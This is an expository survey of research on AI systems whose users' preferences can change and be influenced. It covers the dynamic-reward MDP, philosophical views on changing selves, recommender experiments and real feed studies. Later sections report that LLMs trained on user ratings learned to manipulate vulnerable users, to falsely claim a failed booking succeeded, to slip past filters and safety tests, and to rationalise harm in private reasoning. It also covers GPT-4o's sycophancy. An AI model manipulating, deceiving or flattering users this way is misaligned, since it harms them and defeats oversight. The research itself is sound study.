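Some inconsistent answers reflect indecision rather than slips or changes of mind. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, re-examined the transcripts of 20 kidney-allocation interviews, each covering three comparisons. In 18 of the interviews, they found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or discomfort with choosing. One participant, who had to choose between a patient with a dependant and ten more years to live and a patient with no dependants and twenty more years, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

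Flanigan and Si model a person whose judgments change between sessions as having several priorities that can conflict without any one outweighing the others. A forced choice hides the conflict, and the person may resolve it differently each time. Flanigan and Si propose letting people report that they are undecided. In their simulations, this substantially reduced the number of questions a learner needed, because a report of indecision shows that the considerations on each side are closely balanced.

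They also prove that comparisons of this kind cannot reveal some priorities, however many a person answers. Suppose a woman wants two kidneys to go to different families and has a very slight preference for her own. When she is asked about either kidney alone, her wish for equality favours neither family, because it depends on where the other kidney goes. Only the slight preference affects her answers, so a standard learner will conclude that both kidneys should go to her family. Other priorities of this sort do affect individual answers, and can make a person with consistent principles look inconsistent.

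People who rate chatbot answers also change their judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat their ratings after three days. Their judgments that one answer was "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the paper tested its models only on the "much better" judgments. Excluding close calls is a practical way to reduce noise, but on moral questions they may be the cases in which people most need to be heard.

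Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 44 cases in which a rater had scored the same exchange with a chatbot at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 57% as non-attitudes, meaning the rater had no real preference to report. One rater gave a routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another 32% were preferences the rater had put together on the spot, 9% came from problems with the task such as careless reading, and only one case looked like a genuine attitude that was still forming. The researchers recommend discarding or discounting non-attitudes, redesigning the questions that produce improvised preferences, and training on genuine preferences. The sample is small, and the classification depends on the researchers' view of which exchanges could support a preference.

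Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a more detailed model of noise could not handle all of these cases, because no such model distinguishes an answer with no preference behind it from one that depends on how the question was asked. They also found that errors need not cancel out. In a second dataset, the less consistent raters judged prompts to be 13 points less harmful on average, so averaging everyone's scores would make the result more permissive. The scale may explain part of this difference, because a rater who scores everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

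### Longer periods and real decisions

Sessions in the kidney study were about 45 hours apart on average, and people who completed all five took a little over eight days. Few people revise their moral outlook in that time, so the study is probably better evidence about noise and early learning than about lasting changes in values. The choices were also hypothetical, and the participants were members of the public who would never have to make them. Medical professionals might be more consistent. About two-thirds of those who passed the attention checks did not provide the three valid sessions needed for the analysis. If the people who stayed were more conscientious than those who left, the study understates how unstable answers are.

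*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. In each of seven surveys, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food to taking risks. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again afterwards. After 17.5% of the events that went ahead, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. From the third survey on, participants could explain in writing why a rating differed from their prediction. The kidney choices lack this kind of evidence.

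The 17.5% figure includes any change that would have occurred without the event, so some of it may be ordinary inconsistency. The participants were also an unusual group, since 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

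## Bob and the conspiracy content: which of a person's changing preferences to serve

Keswani and colleagues left open whether a machine should serve a person's latest preferences, earlier ones, or some combination. The researchers observed their participants changing their minds, but an assistant that someone uses every day can also cause such changes, and its training may give it an incentive to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Suppose the assistant learned in training that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than nagging does, and so helped to change what Alice wants. She is now truly content, though her earlier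 self would have been horrified.

### A model in which preferences can change

In the original assistance game, chance draws the parameter θ once and it never changes. Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, let it change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has five parts:

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in.
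- A is the set of actions open to the machine.
- T gives the probability of each next world state and next cognitive state, given the current ones and the machine's action.
- R_θ is a reward function, with one for each cognitive state θ.

A cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person judges the machine's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count hunger or a corrected belief as a change in what someone wants. But current methods of learning rewards can't distinguish such changes from changes in preferences, so R_θ stands for whatever such a method would learn from the person at that moment. They also assume that the machine knows every reward function and how each action changes the person, so more data would not remove the difficulties that follow.

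Each reward function can score any action, including actions the machine takes while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a sober person can have views about what a machine should do for them when they are drunk. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

The main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook.

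| Action at each step | Original Bob's score | Conspiracy-theorist Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy content | −100 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |

Original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. Bob the conspiracy theorist wants the system always to show it to him, even if he were to stop being one. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

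### Adding up satisfaction as Bob feels it

It might seem fair to score each step by how Bob feels at that step and add up the scores. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. The first piece of conspiracy content reaches the original Bob and scores −100. Each later piece reaches a conspiracy theorist and scores 100. Over H steps the total is:

−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

Doing nothing earns 10 × H. Over two steps, influencing Bob earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. The system therefore influences Bob whenever H exceeds 2, because his objection counts once while his later approval counts at every remaining step.

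A defender of real-time reward could say that −100 must be the wrong number. If becoming a conspiracy theorist would be so bad for Bob, he should score it lower, and lower still over a longer period. Carroll and colleagues reply that the conspiracy-theorist Bob could then raise his scores to ensure the influence went ahead, and neither Bob would have a reason to stop adjusting his scores.

Adding up the rewards also requires that both Bobs score on the same scale. In another example, the original person scores doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced person scores them at 25 and 20. Both prefer that the machine do nothing. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, but the best policy under real-time reward earns 185 by influencing the person nine times and stopping at the last step. This policy overrides a preference that both selves share because the influenced person scores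 everything higher. This is a more serious objection than Bob's case, since nobody could defend the result as siding with one self against the other.

A designer who treats Bob's outlook as one more fact about the world, and uses a single reward function that takes it into account, still has to choose an objective. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary decision model with one fixed reward function can express any objective the designer chooses, so using one doesn't settle the choice. The most natural single function scores each step by Bob's outlook at that step, which is the same as choosing real-time reward.

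### Serving only the original preferences

A machine that scores every step by the preferences Bob starts with will leave him alone if he isn't yet a conspiracy theorist. If he already is one when the machine learns his preferences, it will keep him one. If he later loses interest by chance, it will convert him back, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences periodically might not help, because if the machine has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask it to continue. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns its reward function from a user who endorses his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

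Ignoring later preferences doesn't remove the incentive to change them either. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his assistant could motivate him. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores his life at −10 at every step. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will still push him into poetry and keep him there. His aversion to poetry doesn't help the assistant meet its objective, but is a side effect of giving him what he initially wanted.

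Carroll and colleagues count such side effects as influence. They compare how a person's reward function develops under a given policy with how it would have developed if the machine had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it changes this development.

### Eight objectives

They compare eight objectives a designer might choose. In addition to the examples of Bob and Derek, the table includes a reader whose recommender system can offer ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait scores higher at first but leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations.

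| Objective | Who judges each step | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step | News |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him as he started | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
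| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at that step without the machine | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the machine may not alter how preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him as he is | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait until the reader is disillusioned |
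| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Final reward assumes that people judge best in hindsight. It gives the machine even more freedom than real-time reward because the original Bob's objection no longer counts, so converting him increases the reward even over a single step. In Derek's case, the machine stops encouraging him just before the end, so that he regains his old ambition in time to approve of the years he spent on poetry.

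Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by allowing for the changes a person would have gone through anyway. But Derek would have kept his ambition without the machine, so the machine still acts on it. This objective also places no value on growth that needs the machine's help, even though the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot is to help people grow. Constrained real-time reward does not let the machine affect how preferences develop. It is safe in all three examples because the machine does nothing or sticks to ordinary news, but the machine may be just as inactive in other cases.

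Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right version of the person, but it doesn't help the designer decide which version is right. The learner that Evans and colleagues built for procrastinators takes this approach by treating undiscounted preferences as the real ones. Even a good choice can have bad side effects, as when the designer chooses the Derek who wants to be a poet.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. UD stands for unambiguous desirability, which a policy has if every reward function the person could come to have gives it at least as high an expected total as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the machine picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy could improve the total for one version of the person without reducing it for another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor,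 Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher all agree that staying undecided is worst, so the machine may encourage either career. In Bob's case, each piece of conspiracy content leaves the original Bob 110 worse off than doing nothing, so only inaction passes.

One of Carroll and colleagues' own examples casts doubt on their claim that ParetoUD guarantees no harm to any self. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one less than he aims for, so a machine can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. His initial self scores the result at 0, up from −1. His anxious self scores it at −5, so he feels worse than before. ParetoUD still permits the influence, because the anxious self also thinks that drinking two is better than drinking one. Each self compares the outcomes with its own state of mind held fixed, so the comparison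 leaves out the harm of becoming anxious. Carroll and colleagues recognise the underlying limitation, which is that their reward functions cannot directly score a change from one outlook to another.

Existing training methods resemble several of these objectives. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come closest to real-time reward. RLHF for chatbots resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, because the rater judges an answer after reading it, and the answer may have persuaded or flattered the rater along the way. If a whole answer counts as a step, RLHF resembles myopic reward. IRL resembles initial reward if giving a demonstration doesn't change the demonstrator. These matches depend on idealised assumptions, such as the system being able to tell the person's state of mind. They also concern only incentives, and researchers have had to measure separately how much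 real systems influence people.

### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge gives her energy, and she then scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, but many people who would want the machine to leave Bob alone would want it to nudge Diana.

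Any objective that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong by these people's standards. One could object that the description should also record what makes conspiracy content different from exercise. Carroll and colleagues accept this for simple cases, where a designer can pick a suitable objective by hand, but they doubt that anyone could do so for a social media feed, where every choice of content nudges people towards some hobbies, holidays or political parties and away from others.

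This adds to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about inferring preferences from behaviour. Here the machine is given Bob's and Diana's preferences in every state of mind, but it still needs a normative assumption about which state of mind's preferences to serve. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage without any theory to help friends whose wishes change. But a friend can seldom change someone's outlook at will.

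### What a shorter horizon fixes

Converting Bob does not raise the total score over one or two steps, which suggests that machines should plan only a short way ahead. With a short horizon, a system cannot learn in training to influence people in ways that take more steps than it plans for, and influence that lowers the score at first has less time to make up the loss. Carroll and colleagues also prove a converse for a simple class of cases with two outlooks, no randomness and no way back after the change. If the person's average long-run score can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then every optimal policy under real-time reward will influence the person once the horizon is long enough, because the continuing gain eventually outweighs the one-time loss from the change.

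A short horizon can also leave out the later harms of influence. A recommender that looks one step ahead always offers clickbait to a reader who still trusts it, because the reader becomes disillusioned only later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a recommender with a longer horizon might also learn how to addict its users.

The incentive to influence someone also doesn't have to grow or shrink steadily as the horizon lengthens. In one constructed example, influence becomes possible at a horizon of two steps but is worthwhile only from six to fifteen. Lengthening the horizon from five steps to ten would therefore create the incentive, and lengthening it further to twenty would remove it.

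It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. That prediction covered everything the user would watch afterwards, although the method looks like planning one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company repeatedly deploys such a system and retrains it on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, the system will end up with the same policy as one that plans over the whole session.

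### Parfit, Elster and Pettigrew

Carroll and colleagues adapted the example of Derek from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which discusses two theories of how to act rationally. According to the present-aim theory, people should act on the aims they have now and give no special weight to the aims they will have later. This is close to initial reward, and the main objection is also that Derek would spend years on a life he hates for an ambition he no longer feels. According to the self-interest theory, people should do what is best for them over their whole lives. But if Derek achieves his greatest ambition and is miserable, the earlier and later Derek will disagree about whether that was best for him, and a machine could not use the theory to decide which of them to believe. Parfit also doubted that anyone could assess a life from outside time, since people always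 make their judgments at a particular moment.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster examined how people's preferences change without their intending it. He calls the results adaptive preferences, like that of the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If such preferences count in full, a machine can satisfy people by getting them to want whatever they already have. Elster gives a reason to discount them by considering how a preference came about as well as what it is for. The main objection is that adapting is often sensible. If someone who can no longer run after an injury comes to love swimming, few people would call the new preference defective. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences along broadly similar lines in 2009. A machine that discounted every preference with such a history would overrule many people who are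 content for good reasons.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes a compromise. A person facing a choice that will change them should take a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. Suppose, for simplicity, that the present Bob has weight w and the Bob who will exist after the machine's choice has weight 1 − w. Showing him conspiracy content then scores −100 × w + 100 × (1 − w) per step, and doing nothing scores 10. With equal weights, the machine does nothing. If the present Bob's weight falls below 0.45, the machine converts him by showing him the content.

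The main objection is that Bob's case gives no basis for choosing w. Carroll and colleagues add that if a person reconsiders the weights at each decision, even reasonable weights can lead to inconsistent plans. They also doubt that the weights are separate from the preferences, since the original Bob's score of −100 presumably already reflects how little he values being a happy conspiracy theorist. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to treating a person as a series of selves to be averaged at all. It argues that this ignores the practical unity that makes someone one person, who makes plans and carries them out over time.

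Pettigrew has also suggested a test for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off afterwards by their own judgment. Bob's conversion would pass, because it changes the preferences he judges by. Pettigrew's test therefore requires the person's agreement both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends this test to longer series of actions and to every self the person might become. It is probably the most useful result of the exchange between the two fields, because it needs no weights or common scale. Its drawback is that a person's least enlightened self can veto an improvement, so the trainer would have to leave Diana on the couch.

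### Work since 2024

Later researchers have extended the problem to groups and to longer periods. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that a group with less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give a machine an incentive to make people more alike. Li and colleagues simulated users whose preferences shift after life events over months of conversation. Later conversations mention the event but not the new preference, so an assistant that only remembers what the user once said will get the new preference wrong. This tests whether an assistant can keep up with a change, but not whether it should have helped to cause or prevent one. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, restate the DR-MDP and propose governing how preferences form.

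Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study lock-in across a whole population. The three researchers, from Google DeepMind, imagine a society in which everyone has a personal assistant and social conditions keep changing. Three points in a space of possible values describe each person's situation. V is what the person values, M is the assistant's model of those values, and E is the set of values that best suits current conditions. Leaving aside random changes and the influence of friends, each step works as follows:

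1. The assistant updates its model, so M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V.
2. The person learns from experience, so V moves a fraction w of the way towards E.
3. The assistant reinforces the values it has learned, which pulls V a fraction α of the way back towards M.

The researchers call α "alignment strength", though they acknowledge that this is an unusual use of the term and that α could also be seen as a type of AI influence. If E moves at a steady speed v, the person ends up trailing behind it by:

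lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

With the paper's default values of λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002, a person whose assistant has no influence trails by 0.04. The lag doubles to 0.08 at α = 0.1 and reaches 0.24 at α = 0.5. But the distance between the person and the assistant's model stays at v/λ, or 0.02, whatever α is. The assistant therefore seems equally accurate to its user however much it holds the user back, and the user keeps relying on it, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. In the paper's model, people use their assistants less only when the distance between person and assistant grows, and at 0.02 they still use them 99.8% of the time.

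They prove that the total error always rises with α, so no fixed amount of influence is better than none. This follows largely from how they set up the model, in which M always trails V when conditions drift steadily and the assistant cannot help anyone adapt. The theorem helps explain how lock-in could arise, but it doesn't establish how likely lock-in is.

They also simulated a sudden, extreme change in conditions. With α = 0.1, people's values soon caught up. With α = 0.5, their values were still far behind when the simulation ended 120 steps later, and people were still relying on their assistants. The researchers also prove that any such gap eventually closes, so the lock-in is long but temporary. By their equations, the slowest-closing part of the gap takes about 20 steps to shrink to 37% of its size if the assistant has no influence, 46 steps at α = 0.1, and 128 at α = 0.5.

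The delay can spread to society as a whole if institutions adapt to what people value. If E moves towards the population's average values at the same rate as individuals learn from E, social conditions change at half the speed they otherwise would, even if the assistants have no influence. The fraction falls to a third at α = 0.1 and a seventh at α = 0.5.

Tomašev and colleagues link their result to Pettigrew's proposal, because an assistant that learns only from a person's history gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones. They suggest that when a user's values fall behind social conditions, the assistant should reduce its influence and update its model of the user faster. In simulation, doing both worked better than only reducing influence, which left the assistant with an outdated model that later pulled the user back toward their old values.

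To do this, the assistant would need to know which values suit current conditions, and the researchers accept that a real system could only estimate this indirectly. The model also assumes that people should follow every change in E, which the researchers admit is wrong for harmful changes, such as the erosion of human rights protections. An assistant that held people to their earlier values might then protect them, but the model would treat its influence as harmful.

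## Recommender systems and chatbots trained on user approval

Bob and his conspiracy content are invented, but Russell believes that social media feeds do something similar to real people. In the 2019 interview in which he discussed Kasparov, he said that algorithms for maximising clicks feed people material from one side of a spectrum until their preferences become extreme, rather than simply showing them what they like. "They're trying to turn you into predictable clickers", he said. People at the extremes are apparently easier to predict, so a feed can make more money from them. *Human Compatible* also lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

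Different parts of Russell's claim need different evidence. A simulation can show that a feed rewarded for clicks has an incentive to influence users. On a real platform, researchers can count what the feed shows people and measure whether their views change when the feed does. The claim also requires that feeds learned to show extreme content because of how it changes users. A simpler possible explanation is that extreme posts get clicks from people as they already are. If so, a feed would learn to show them even if they never changed anyone's mind.

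### Simulated recommenders

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) tested the incentive to shift users' preferences on simulated users. Each user's preference is a point on a circle. At each of ten steps, the recommender offers a selection of items and the user makes a Boltzmann-rational choice, which is partly random but favours items they prefer. The user's preference then drifts towards whatever would make the expected content more enjoyable. The researchers made users' choices less random in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from users who moved there.

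Researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step and another to maximise it over the whole period. The long-term recommender drove users' preferences into a single region, far from where they started. The short-term one did the same to a lesser degree. The researchers then scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: those the users held at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random.

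| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with all three scores in its objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender performed best when judged by the preferences it had helped to create and worst by the other two standards. Adding those standards to its objective reduced engagement somewhat but kept users' preferences much closer to what they would otherwise have been.

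A company could not calculate these scores from its own data, because it can observe users' clicks but not their preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on records of simulated users' choices and used it to predict how their preferences would change under a new recommender. The network overestimated the long-term recommender's total across the three scores, predicting 8.91 when the true total was 6.33. But its estimates still placed that recommender well below the one with the broader objective, which a company would need to know before launch.

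The researchers chose a setting in which a recommender would act on its incentive, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. They designed the simulated users to be malleable and to become more predictable in certain places. The simulation therefore shows what follows from Russell's premises, but gives no evidence that the premises are true of people.

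*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives the example of a recommender that offers a user 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Every article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender has only a tally of its recommendations and the user's clicks, with no direct information about anyone's opinions.

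A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to first identify the user's political leaning. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half of the session, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It showed centrist content to centrists, whom the articles could not polarise.

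The middle phase increases total clicks because a small rise in the user's later click rate outweighs the clicks lost. Showing the left-wing user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 of a click on average. With 15 left-wing articles still to come, the recommender more than recovers this loss if the user's chance of clicking on each of them rises by more than two percentage points.

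Kasirzadeh and Evans also define "user tampering" in a way that separates Russell's explanation from the simpler one. A recommender exploits user tampering if it would have learned to make different recommendations in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' preferences. A feed that showed extreme posts only because they attract clicks would show the same posts in both worlds. The definition is hard to apply outside a simulation, since no company can run its feed on people whose preferences never change.

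The researchers took the polarisation rule, in simplified form, from studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people more polarised. Their recommender therefore makes people more extreme by showing them what they dislike, which is a different mechanism from Russell's. This strategy earned only about as many clicks as a crude alternative that recommended ten articles at random and then stuck to whichever source had done best. The algorithm nevertheless arrived at the polarising strategy each time the researchers retrained it, which shows that an algorithm can settle on manipulation even when a harmless strategy would have done nearly as well.

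### Experiments on real feeds

The best evidence on how a commercial feed affects people comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They worked independently of the company, which let users choose either feed at the time.

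The researchers used a browser extension to compare what the two feeds showed the same people. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the liberal share rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, and posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes. These figures are consistent with a feed that selects for engagement, but they measure only what people were shown, so they cannot establish whether anyone's views changed.

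Some views did change. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They also kept up their use of X more than those who stayed on the chronological feed.

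The study measured a real algorithm's effect on what people think, but the result does not match Russell's description well. A feed that pushed everyone towards the nearer extreme should have moved Democrats to the left, but their views hardly changed, although the sample was too small for a reliable comparison between groups. Affective polarisation, which means warmth towards one's own party combined with hostility to the other, did not change either. This is limited evidence against Russell, because people can adopt more extreme policy views without disliking their opponents more. The study did not measure whether users had become easier to predict, so it did not test his explanation of the algorithm's behaviour.

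People who switched the other way, from the algorithm to the chronological feed, did not change their views. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off. In a small subsample of people who started on the chronological feed, those who had switched to the algorithm would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts on returning to the chronological feed than those who had never switched. However, people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it over X's default, the algorithmic feed, so they may have differed from people who started on the algorithmic feed in ways that affected how they responded to a switch.

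If the explanation is right, it changes how to interpret the best-known evidence against Russell. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Other experiments in the same project, which reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources, had similar results. But these people had already used the algorithm, and removing it for a few months does not undo what it may have done earlier. In a separate experiment in 2018, people who stopped using Facebook became less polarised.

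In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder posts before users saw them. Moving hostile partisan posts down the feed for ten days reduced affective polarisation by about two points on a 100-point scale.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X. They assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five alternatives for six months around the 2024 US election. Some alternatives promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and one added news from reliable sources. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other by 1.5 points, as much as it has typically grown in two and a half years. The researchers had registered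 ten outcomes in advance. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, at least one result would still reach this level of significance about 40% of the time. The similarity to the earlier finding makes chance a less likely explanation.

This supports Russell's premise that the order of posts can affect what people feel about politics, but counts against his premise that a platform has to polarise people to keep their attention. The alternatives reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased time on X by 0.32 minutes. The extension worked only on computers, so it did not cover most social media use.

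Users reported a slightly worse experience on the platforms, mainly those who saw added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The added news was also one of the two changes that did most to reduce polarisation, so a feed that learned from users' satisfaction would have had some reason to drop it. Stray and colleagues set out to change people's attitudes, and they acknowledge that this raises ethical questions. Even without a commercial incentive to influence people, somebody would still have to decide which influence is acceptable.

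A lasting change in what people click on does not necessarily mean that their preferences have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The pattern of changes suggested that the recommender had used people's behaviour during the campaign to learn about interests they may have had all along, and had rearranged their feeds to match. Someone who looked only at clicks could easily have concluded that the campaign or the feed had given people new preferences.

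### Learning whom to manipulate

A feed can only choose among posts that others have written, while a chatbot can write whatever earns its user's approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when developers train a chatbot on ratings from its own users instead of from paid raters. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. The same model also played the users and supplied their ratings, except in one setting, where OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and trained the chatbot to produce more like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones.

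They tried four settings:

- Users in a therapy-like conversation said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings for encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to go.
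- Users were undecided about trying something harmful, and rated the conversation higher if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- Users asked about politics in a way that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. At first, every simulated user rewarded them. This is unrealistic, especially in the therapy setting, where many real people would prefer honest advice. The researchers then reduced the share of users who rewarded harmful encouragement to 2%. The model still learned to encourage those users, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

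The model could tell users apart because each conversation began with background about the person. For the 2%, the background implied that the user was gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and for the rest it implied independence. The same model gave opposite advice to two users whose descriptions differed only in these traits. Other differences in the background also made targeting possible, so it did not depend on labelling anyone as gullible.

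Suppose ordinary users approve only of sound advice and the vulnerable 2% approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice then wins approval 98% of the time, and encouraging everyone wins it 2% of the time. A model that identifies the vulnerable users and encourages only them wins approval every time. It gains only two percentage points over sound advice for everyone, but the ratings don't penalize it, and an inspector who read 50 random conversations would expect to find one bad one.

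Adding standard safety data to the training mix did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the mix. It did improve the model's scores on tests for flattery and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. Even without the safety data, those tests often detected no change, and they detected none when 2% of users were vulnerable.

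The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

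When the researchers let the trained model write out private reasoning before it answered, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They are cautious about this finding because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer. But the finding suggests that checking the reasoning for signs of bad intent would not be reliable.

Training the model to plan only one or two turns ahead did not prevent any of this behaviour, because it can flatter a user in a single turn. Attempts to train over as many as ten turns were unstable and did not make the behaviour significantly worse.

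The model in these experiments mostly found users who were already easy to please and gave them what they rewarded, rather than making users easier to please. The setting with undecided users comes closest to Russell's claim, because the model's advice changed what users did, which in turn raised their ratings, but the researchers call this setting unrealistic. Since every user was simulated, the experiments show what a model can learn from flawed ratings but not how many real people would give them. For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which models trained with RLHF learned to mislead human raters about whether answers to factual and programming questions were correct.

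### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder version of the problem reached the public less than six months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

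OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that memory sometimes makes flattery worse.

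OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's flattery before release. The model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests that could delay a release measured flattery. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt "slightly off", though their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to these impressions and released the model.

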